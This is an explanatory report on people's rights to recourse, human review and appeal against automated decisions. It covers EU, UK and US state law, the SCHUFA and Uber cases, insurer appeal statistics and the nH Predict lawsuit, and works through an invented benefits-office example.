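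That is a good answer to the claim that recourse is a distraction, but it doesn't lighten the burden. Two of their practical proposals do more to lighten it. A relative or an appointed representative could act for someone who is ill or struggles with paperwork. The deployer could also limit how much effort it will recommend, and tell people plainly when a change would exceed that limit and is probably not worth attempting. If many people get this message, the fault probably lies in the system. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Alfano, 2023), a later summary of the argument, therefore calls recourse a second line of defence, after making systems accurate and refusing to use bad ones.

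The methods in this section may therefore be more useful to the lender than to the applicant. If a lender calculates before launch that a fifth of refused people could never qualify, or that young adults would have to do far more than others, it can change the model without requiring refused applicants to do anything.

### Does anyone use these methods?

There is no well-documented case of a lender, employer or public agency that gives refused people advice calculated with these methods. König and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations are widely used to guide applicants, but they don't name an organisation that does so. The closest known example is the Credit Score Simulator from Credit Karma, an American personal finance company. Barocas and colleagues mention the simulator as a tool for exploring the effect of changes. It deals with a credit score, but a lender may also consider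 other things.

American lenders send rejected applicants a notice with the main reasons for the refusal, usually no more than four. Barocas and colleagues explain that such a notice can list "length of residence" without specifying how much longer the applicant would need to stay at her address. Even if she guesses correctly that longer is better, she doesn't know whether one more year would be enough.

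Evidence on how people respond to recourse advice is also scarce. The results from Ustun, Karimi, Kothari, König and their colleagues all come from calculations on datasets or simulated applicants. They show what a model would do if people changed certain facts, but not whether real applicants would understand the advice, follow it or benefit from it. In 2019 Barocas and colleagues called for studies of what people do after receiving an explanation, and suggested learning from how earlier applicants had succeeded from a similar starting point. Lenders could begin with their records of people who applied twice. Plečko and colleagues have developed methods for this kind of data, and the records could show how often a change that should have led to approval did so.

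## When does the law entitle a person to a human decision or review?

The cleaner whose back pay triggered a flag may want a person to read her payslips. Her legal right to this depends on where she lives, what the decision was about and how large a part the software played in it.

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit or being refused a loan online would qualify. The Court of Justice treats the article as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

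The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision entirely to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also protect people, but Article 22 lets the legislature decide how. The benefits office would probably rely on such a law, so the cleaner's right to a human reviewer would depend on her country's rules.

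Even where these safeguards apply, they come after the decision, so for most people Article 22 is a right to human review of a decision rather than a right to have a human make it. For example, a bank that meets the contract exception can use software to refuse a thousand applicants and then have a person review only the cases of those who ask.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

If the office has a caseworker confirm each flag, it can argue that its decisions are not solely automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply. The cleaner would then lose both the ban and the safeguards, even if the caseworker spent 30 seconds on her file and changed nothing. But under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

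Guidelines don't bind courts, but some judges have taken the same approach. In April 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal considered the cases of several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the dismissals, but the court held that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice narrowed the gap further that December, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her. If this argument had succeeded, Article 22 might have applied to neither company. The agency had only supplied a number, and the lender could say that an employee had signed the refusal, even though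 that employee would not have known how the agency calculated the score.

The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the referring German court, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. SCHUFA therefore needed to fall under one of the three exceptions, and the Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided one.

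After SCHUFA, having a human make the final decision no longer protects the company that produced the score. But the judgment doesn't settle how much reliance on the score is too much. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers almost certainly draws strongly on the score, while one that refuses 60 may not. The case involved two separate organisations, but its reasoning also fits a single office whose caseworkers nearly always follow its own software. A claimant making that argument would need to know how often the caseworkers override the software, and the office has no reason to volunteer that figure.

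### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest fine under Article 22 began with a 2020 complaint to the French data protection authority, CNIL. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, filed it on behalf of Uber drivers, who numbered 171 according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

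Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for possible fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't mean to complete. According to the Dutch authority, it also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. Deactivated drivers could no longer earn through Uber. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority classed all these deactivations as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

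The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026, partly for telling drivers too little about the automated decisions. The fine is the second largest that any regulator has imposed under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU.

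Uber called the decision wrong and the fine disproportionate. It said that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It added that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended on the other ground, suspected fraud. Drivers also lose income during even a short suspension. Uber's claim about permanent deactivations contradicts the regulator's finding, and a court will have to decide who is right.

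The fine is large relative to the number of drivers (126) because the authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board, and has appealed. There was no final ruling when the board published its summary on 8 October.

The appeal may also clarify how much human involvement the law requires. The regulator found none, which made the legal question easy. If Uber can prove that employees looked at the permanent deactivations, the judges will have to consider what those employees read and whether they could have decided differently. A fine punishes Uber but does not compensate the drivers for lost income. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation, six years after the original complaint.

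### The AI Act applies even when a person decides

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply even if a person makes the final decision, so they avoid the argument over "solely". They cover a list of uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

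Under these articles, the cleaner's caseworker would have to be able to override the flag, and the cleaner could ask what part the flag had played. The articles don't entitle her to have someone reconsider her case, so for that she would still need Article 22 or her country's law on appeals.

She would also have to wait until 2 December 2027, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

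The European Commission has separately proposed to loosen Article 22. Its November 2025 draft would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may use them. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. At present, a bank that could easily employ loan officers may find it hard to argue that full automation is "necessary". The regulation that postponed the AI Act's rules did not include these changes, which will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt them.

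### Britain, the United States and Australia

Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations there may make significant decisions by software alone on any lawful ground except the new one for pre-approved interests, if they offer safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, still face stricter conditions. The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so a person's signature alone doesn't exempt a decision from the rules.

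New rules start to apply in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 26-189* in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI law that never took effect. California's rules come from its privacy regulator, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. The table compares both states' rules with the British rules, the long-standing American notices for people refused credit, and a disclosure duty that Australia is adding to its privacy law.

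| | UK | Colorado | California | US credit notices | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | System's output is a more than minimal factor and affects a decision on, for example, jobs, homes, loans or benefits | Significant decision without human involvement | Refusal of credit, automated or not | Software uses personal information to make, or contribute substantially and directly to, a decision with significant effects |
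| Notice | Information about the decision | Before use; a prominent public notice is enough | Before use, when collecting the data or earlier | Usually within 30 days of a complete application | In the privacy policy |
| Explanation | No set list of reasons | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome: the decision and the system's role in it | On request: how the system processed the person's data, and its output | Specific main reasons | Kinds of decision and data, with nothing about the individual case |
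| Human review | On request | On request, if "commercially reasonable" | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | None | None |
| Who enforces | Data protection regulator; people can also sue | Attorney general only | Privacy agency and attorney general | Federal regulators; applicants can sue over credit discrimination law | Privacy regulator |
| Start | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1970s | 10 December 2026 |

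The trigger matters most because it determines whether a person has any of the other rights. Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants, and a manager reads every CV along with its score. In California, the manager counts as human involvement if she knows how to interpret the score, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. The employer then owes the applicants nothing under these rules. In Colorado, even with such a manager, a rejected applicant can still ask for an explanation and a review if the score was more than a trivial factor and affected the result.

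California's rules also leave out smaller companies. They apply only to a business that has annual revenue above about $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such threshold and covers nonprofits too. But where California's rules apply, they can give people more, because a business must either let them opt out of the automated decision in advance or let them appeal to someone who can overturn it. Exceptions include systems that only assess ability for hiring or admission and do so without unlawful discrimination.

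The credit notices have a different advantage, because a lender must give reasons whether a model or a loan officer refused the applicant. It can't avoid this duty by claiming that a person decided. But the applicant has no right to have the decision reviewed. Australia's duty is the weakest of the five for an individual. Someone who reads a company's privacy policy may learn that software makes a certain kind of decision, but not why it refused her.

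### What Colorado would count as meaningful review

Colorado's statute has the most detailed definition of review. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, must not default to the system's output, and needs enough information to understand the system's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the result. Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials without opening a file would fail this test, but the statute largely exempts health insurers because federal health privacy law already covers them.

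In August 2026 the state published draft rules that go further, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under that draft:

- The reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers may not steer her, and the deployer must protect her from retaliation.
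- No automated decision system may assist in the review.
- The deployer must reply within 45 days with specific reasons, and must suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible.
- The deployer must keep a record of who did the review, when, with what evidence and why she decided as she did.

These rules address several failures that make review a formality, such as the pressure some managers put on Polish job advisers. The records would also reveal a reviewer who got through 50 cases in 10 seconds. But the draft sets no minimum time per case or limit on workload, so a deployer could still give a well-trained, well-protected reviewer far too many cases.

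What a reviewer must examine depends on the complaint. In one example in the draft, a landlord refuses to renew a tenant's lease because a system counted rental violations she had been cleared of. Rerunning the system would not help because it cannot take the clearance into account, so the reviewer must read the tenant's evidence. In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer need only check that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off.

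The second example is troubling because a system can work exactly as intended and still apply a bad rule, as the American hospital software did when it predicted cost instead of illness. The cleaner would do better than the shop's customer because, under the draft, reviewers should read new evidence where the system lacked important information or the case was unusual, but she would have to know to send her payslips.

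The draft's rules on explanation might help her with that. A deployer would have to state the main reasons specifically, disclose any score that was among them, and identify any inference it had drawn and the data behind it. If missing information caused the refusal, the deployer would have to list what was missing in its letter. A deployer that can't accurately explain the main reasons would break the rules, so it would bear the risk of using an opaque model. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Colorado's deployers may still withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so.

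A deployer also owes review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that Article 22 lacks. Under the draft, what is reasonable depends on factors such as the harm, whether it can be reversed, the deployer's size and the cost of the review, and the deployer must prove its case with specific evidence. The draft presumes that review is reasonable when the outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, unless review is impossible or could not change the result. This presumption does not cover a shop's refusal to give someone a credit card.

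The department replaced this text with an interim draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on the 26th. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January.

### A right that nobody can enforce yet

People in Colorado will have these rights from 1 January 2027, but a federal court has blocked their enforcement. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the state's earlier AI law as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case. The attorney general agreed to a pause because the legislature was about to rewrite the law. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars him from opening investigations or taking enforcement action under the earlier law or any replacement passed in the same session, which includes Senate Bill 26-189.

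The bar on enforcement covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI can file that request up to 28 days after the final rules are adopted. If the attorney general adopts them on 31 December, xAI could file as late as 28 January, and the court would rule some time later. As the order is worded, he could not penalise violations from the protected period even after it ended. Someone refused a flat in January could ask for a review, but if the landlord ignored her, the state could do nothing under this law.

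She couldn't enforce the new duties herself either, because only the attorney general can. The statute gives individuals no new right to sue, though they keep their existing rights, for example under discrimination law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the first year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 and assumed the law would need two-fifths of one full-time post.

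The order may not last long. The National Law Review notes that the new statute dropped the algorithmic discrimination duties that xAI's lawsuit mainly challenged, which makes many of the company's claims moot. xAI could still find grounds to challenge the new law's disclosure duties.

### Objections from business and from campaigners

Technology companies object most to the scope of Colorado's law. CCIA (2026), an industry trade association, contrasts the law's threshold with California's and wants the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a human keeps full authority over the decision. This would simplify compliance, but formal authority is a poor sign of who is actually deciding. Participants in the American hiring experiment were free to choose and still followed a biased system. CCIA's presumption would exempt many decisions of that kind.

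The US Chamber of Commerce makes a better argument about the October draft, which presumes that a system influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. He is right that agreement alone doesn't prove influence, but the deployer can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its reviewer independently examined substantial information. The deployer is much better placed to produce that evidence than the person it refused.

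Crenshaw also objects to a duty to name every source of personal data, including a data broker's suppliers, as unworkable for companies with many vendors. The statute requires only "types, categories, and sources". A company may well struggle to trace data through several brokers, but the name of the source can be the most useful part of the letter for the person affected, because she then knows where to get a wrong record corrected.

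Crenshaw points out that the state has published no estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. Reviewing cases on request should at least take less staff time than reviewing all of them. If a tenth of the 1,250 people the invented benefits office flags asked for a review, and each review took an hour, the office would spend 125 hours, half the time it would need to give every flag 12 minutes. The office saves time by not reviewing the cases of people who don't ask, and some of them will be among the 450 whom the system flagged wrongly.

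The complaint about timing is harder to answer. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, expected final rules in the last quarter of the year, weeks before companies must comply. It also argues that parts of the August draft exceed the department's legal powers. The Chamber wants at least twelve months after the final rules. Companies have known the statute's main duties since May, but they can't finish their letters or train their reviewers until they know the details. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Crenshaw replies that such a promise isn't binding, though for now the court order protects companies more firmly.

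Campaigners think the law is too lenient on deployers. In July the American privacy organisation EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the state to use the rules to close loopholes in the statute. In October EPIC called the draft rules a positive step but warned that deployers could still use some provisions to evade responsibility.

Exemptions in Colorado's law could leave some Uber drivers without a right to human review. The law covers work only if it creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so a self-employed driver whom software deactivates for low ratings would probably not qualify. The law also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so a driver suspended for suspected fraud might not qualify even if she were an employee. A benefits agency could try to avoid reviews in the same way, by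 describing the software that flags claims as a fraud-prevention tool. Exempting these decisions from review goes much further than is needed to protect fraud teams' legitimate secrets, because someone can read a claimant's payslips without telling her how the system detects fraud.

The lack of a private right to sue makes each of these gaps harder to close. The French drivers also relied on a regulator to fine Uber, but the GDPR lets them seek compensation in court themselves. A Coloradan whose request for review goes unanswered can only complain to the attorney general, who may not take up the case. Businesses fear private lawsuits over small mistakes in notices. Lawmakers could address that concern by allowing people to sue only when a deployer wrongly refuses a review.

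## How often do people contest automated decisions, and does it work?

In the invented example, the benefits office still refuses 300 people who qualify after its caseworkers have reviewed the flags. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, appeals help 24 people and leave 276 without the money. The main problem is how few people appeal. Raising the appeal rate to 30%, with the same success rate, would help 48 more people, whereas if every current appeal succeeded, only six more would be helped.

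People contesting a decision can drop out at several points. The cleaner has to learn that software flagged her claim, find a ground for objecting, gather evidence and reach a reviewer who can reverse the decision. Someone must then update other records to match, such as the note of suspected fraud. If four in five of those who reached each step got through it, about a third would get through all five.

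Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, names five ways for a challenge to fail. In the cleaner's case, they would look like this:

| Failure | The cleaner's position |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The office stops her payments without giving a reason |
| Explanation without evidence | The letter says her income was too high, but she can't see which figures the office used |
| Evidence without a forum | She has her payslips, but nobody accepts appeals |
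| A forum without standards | Someone reads her appeal, but no rule says what would make it succeed |
| Standards without remedies | The office admits its mistake but leaves the suspicion of fraud on her record |

Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on opacity and neglected the other four.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises two choices that the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban describe for lawmakers designing a right to contest. The first is whether to write a rule that fixes details such as deadlines in advance, or a standard that grants the right and leaves the details to others. The second is whether to regulate only the procedure or to list the grounds on which a person should win. Article 22 of the GDPR looks like a procedural standard, since it lets people contest a decision without specifying how or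 on what grounds. American law on credit card bills is nearly the opposite. It lists the errors a cardholder can dispute, sets deadlines for both sides, and stops the card company from collecting the disputed amount until it has investigated. The cleaner would find a law like that easier to use if it covered disputes over back pay.

### Which evidence should overturn a decision?

For Freiesleben and colleagues, contestability starts from the presumption that a decision may be wrong, and looks for evidence to overturn it. They judge the deployer by its own standards. Let p(x) be the true probability that a claim with the facts x is ineligible, and τ the office's threshold. With perfect knowledge of both, the office would flag the claim only if

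p(x) > τ.

In practice, the office has an estimated probability p̂ and recorded facts x̃, so it flags the claim if p̂(x̃) > τ. When the two tests give different answers, the decision is "epistemically contestable", because the office's own threshold doesn't support it. The decision is "normatively contestable" if the claim is actually eligible, regardless of the probabilities.

They accept three kinds of evidence against a decision, including a factual error in the record whose correction would change the result, and overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model did not use. For example, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might produce earlier drafts.

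The cleaner's payslips could count as either. If the law spreads back pay over the months in which people earned it, the €2,400 recorded for March is wrong, and the office can rerun the model with €800 a month. But if the model can't represent back pay, the payslips are evidence for overruling its result, and someone has to judge how much they matter because the model can't estimate that.

The third kind is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about a person. Suppose the office could have chosen any of 100 such models, and 70 would flag the cleaner while 30 would not. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This is a good reason for someone to read her file, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision, because the disagreement doesn't show which models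 are wrong, and most of them agree with the office.

Ordinary explanations provide less support for contesting a decision. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, which conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict, even when common sense is right, shows only that the model errs somewhere among similar cases, so the decision about this applicant could still be correct.

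Huang and Grote ask only whether counterfactual explanations can justify reviewing a decision, which requires weaker evidence than overturning it. Discrimination is the most promising case. A jobseeker who learns that she would have got an interview if she were white has a strong reason to demand a review, even if the employer can name other changes that would also have helped. But the employer has little incentive to tell her. The right counterfactual can also be hard to find, because changing only her race or only her sex might not reverse the refusal, even if changing both would. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to test.

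### Evidence in legal disputes

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. In 2023 the EEOC secured $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup because the outputs of its hiring software showed that the software filtered out older applicants. Eric Loomis could not verify his COMPAS score, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld its use in 2016.

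The difference in success rates is a poor guide to how much other people would benefit from having evidence. Stewart says the difference is almost certainly due to selection, and his method adds to the problem. He searched for regulators' settlements and findings, many of which count as wins by definition. He also coded plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so a strong case was likely to count as one with evidence.

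Plaintiffs had full access to the evidence in all six cases against online platforms, but lost every one because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability.

### Appeals against American health insurers

Most disputes never reach a court. The best figures on ordinary appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans get their public health insurance. Insurers must approve some treatments in advance, a process called prior authorisation. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. That makes about 380,000 appeals that succeeded at least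 partly and 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) adds figures for 2025, including some for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes:

| Programme | Year | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
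| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 2025 | – | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers | 2025 | – | 47% |
| Federal insurance marketplace, largest insurers | 2025 | – | 43% |
| Traditional Medicare | 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The later Medicare Advantage figure of 67% covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% doesn't show a trend.

Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the totals they report don't separate refusals made or recommended by software from those made by staff. The data can show how often people appeal against a partly automated process, but not whether they appeal more or less often when software is involved.

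### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits office cleared only eligible claims, and the 1,100 remaining refusals consist of 300 eligible and 800 ineligible people. The office is then wrong about 27% of the people it refuses. If 30 of the eligible people appeal, nobody else does, and 24 win, the overturn rate is 80%. If 40 ineligible people also appeal and lose, the rate falls to 34% (24 of 70), even though the office has made the same mistakes.

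About 9% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 were appealed successfully, and about 2% unsuccessfully. Nobody reviewed the rest, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong refusals could have been anywhere from 9% to 98%.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer needed. In that case the refusal was reasonable given the information available, although the patient still had to wait for treatment. Partial reversals also count as successes, such as when an insurer refuses ten therapy sessions and later agrees to five.

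Finally, outside review may affect how often appeals succeed. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the marketplace have no such automatic step. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers check their refusals more carefully on appeal, which could help explain why more of those appeals succeed.

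Differences between insurers are just as hard to interpret. In 2024, Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed refusals and Centene reversed 95.5%. Centene also refused an unusually high share of requests, so it may have refused too readily. Or it may have asked for paperwork that doctors tended to supply only on appeal.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, has made an overturn rate widely known as an error rate. The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her with about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes what happened to Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation,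 and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, which began in November 2023.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders will appeal, according to *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a summary by the law firm AGG. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that the 90% is the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed. If both figures held for 10,000 refusals, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. The 0.2% is far below the lowest appeal rate among the large insurers in KFF's data, which was 1.6% of refusals. KFF counts all treatments that need prior authorisation, so the two figures may measure different things.

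How far the decisions were automated is disputed. UnitedHealth says the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise", and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that question for later. Potter cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is accurate, employees could have made every decision themselves and still had little freedom to depart from the prediction.

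The judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluates the staff who recommend care. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool, so the plaintiffs may learn what role the predictions played but be unable to check how good they were.

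Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The plaintiffs also want compensation for overpaying for their insurance. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth had raised a defence to that claim too late (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

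### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, gives users several protections that Stewart's American plaintiffs lacked. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give reasons and state whether it used automated means. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. They can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. If the user wins there, the platform pays the body's fees, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

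The law therefore gives users notice of a decision and a way to contest it, but only a weak remedy. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, though smaller platforms are exempt from most of these duties. The reversal figures have the same limits as the insurers' figures. A user who explains that a post was a joke may win because she has supplied context, and users who write a new post instead of complaining aren't counted.

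### What helps people appeal

Advisers can help with the steps that people find hardest. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. He knew his diagnosis but may not have realised that it could have affected his results. Huang and Grote propose giving people a caseworker who knows the system and earlier disputes, and can suggest what to ask the model. The cleaner's adviser might similarly ask whether any of her March wages were for earlier months.

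In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface that would help them understand and challenge a system that detects welfare fraud. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted short explanations that took account of how a client might feel on reading them. The University of Vienna study is good evidence of what counsellors need, but as a design project it doesn't show whether the interface would lead to more successful appeals.

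A more specific decision letter can give people some of the help they would otherwise need from an adviser. In a comment on Colorado's October draft rules, described in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill points out that a jobseeker can do little if told only that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer writes that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record and dispute how the employer counted.

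Automatic review reaches people who would never appeal. Suppose the benefits office requests payslips, spends an hour reviewing each of its 1,100 refusals, and finds half of the 300 mistakes. It would help 150 people instead of the 24 who win if 70 appeal. It would also take 1,100 hours, about seven for each person helped, compared with about three for appeals. The office could reduce the hours by reviewing only refusals that followed a sudden jump in income.

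Continuing payments during an appeal prevents much of the harm. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare recipients must get a hearing before the state cuts off their benefits. The usual objection is cost. If the office pays €1,000 a month and takes three months to decide, the 40 ineligible people who appeal would receive €120,000, which the office may never recover. If the prospect of continued payments led all 800 to appeal, the total would be €2.4 million. Deciding faster limits this cost without cutting off anyone's payments during the appeal. Reading 70 appeals at an hour each takes one person about two weeks, and in that time the 40 would receive only about €20,000.

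### When AI writes or decides the appeals

A language model can turn a refusal letter and a set of payslips into an appeal within minutes. Tools such as Fight Health Insurance already draft appeals for American patients. Such tools could help with the biggest weakness in the benefits example, which is that 90% of wrongly refused people never appeal.

Suppose such a tool triples the number of eligible people who appeal, from 30 to 90. At the old success rate, 72 would win instead of 24. But the tool also makes appealing easier for the 800 ineligible people. If 240 of them appeal instead of 40, the office has 330 appeals to read instead of 70. With the same staff, the time for each appeal falls from an hour to less than 13 minutes. If hurried reviewers recognised fewer than 27% of the valid appeals, fewer eligible people would win than without the tool.

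A polished letter isn't much use if the facts are missing or wrong. The cleaner's appeal depends on showing which months her wages covered. If a model generated a plausible but false reason for her high income, she could look dishonest. A tool that prompted her for details of back pay would help more. Schmude and colleagues found that conversational explanations let counsellors ask questions more flexibly, but that human intervention remained crucial when they contested a decision.

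Much less is known about what happens when AI also decides the appeals. The insurers' published figures don't show whether software handled any appeals. KFF thinks technology such as AI partly explains why the median response time for requests is only about a day, but that figure is for first decisions. The Digital Services Act bans fully automated complaint decisions but lets software assist staff, whereas Colorado's August draft would have kept automated decision systems out of reviews altogether.

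The case for such limits is strongest when the office would reuse the original model, which would return the same result from the same facts without anyone considering the objection. A different system that reads payslips could do better than a caseworker with 13 minutes. The office could test that system on old appeals, although these come only from people who chose to appeal and may differ from other cases.

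The office could also let software grant appeals but not reject them. A human would then read every wrongly refused person's appeal before it could be rejected. This would save limited time, because most of the appeals should fail. If the software correctly granted 50 of the 330, staff would still have 280 to read.

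## How are errors that affect thousands of people found, stopped and repaired?

A successful appeal would restart the cleaner's payments, but it wouldn't change how the benefits office treats other people's back pay. To fix the system, the office has to change the rule, find everyone it has already applied the rule to, and correct their cases. Public agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have had to attempt this after errors that affected tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

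### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The software took her income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what she had reported. If the two differed, she had to explain why, and if she didn't, the department decided she owed it money.

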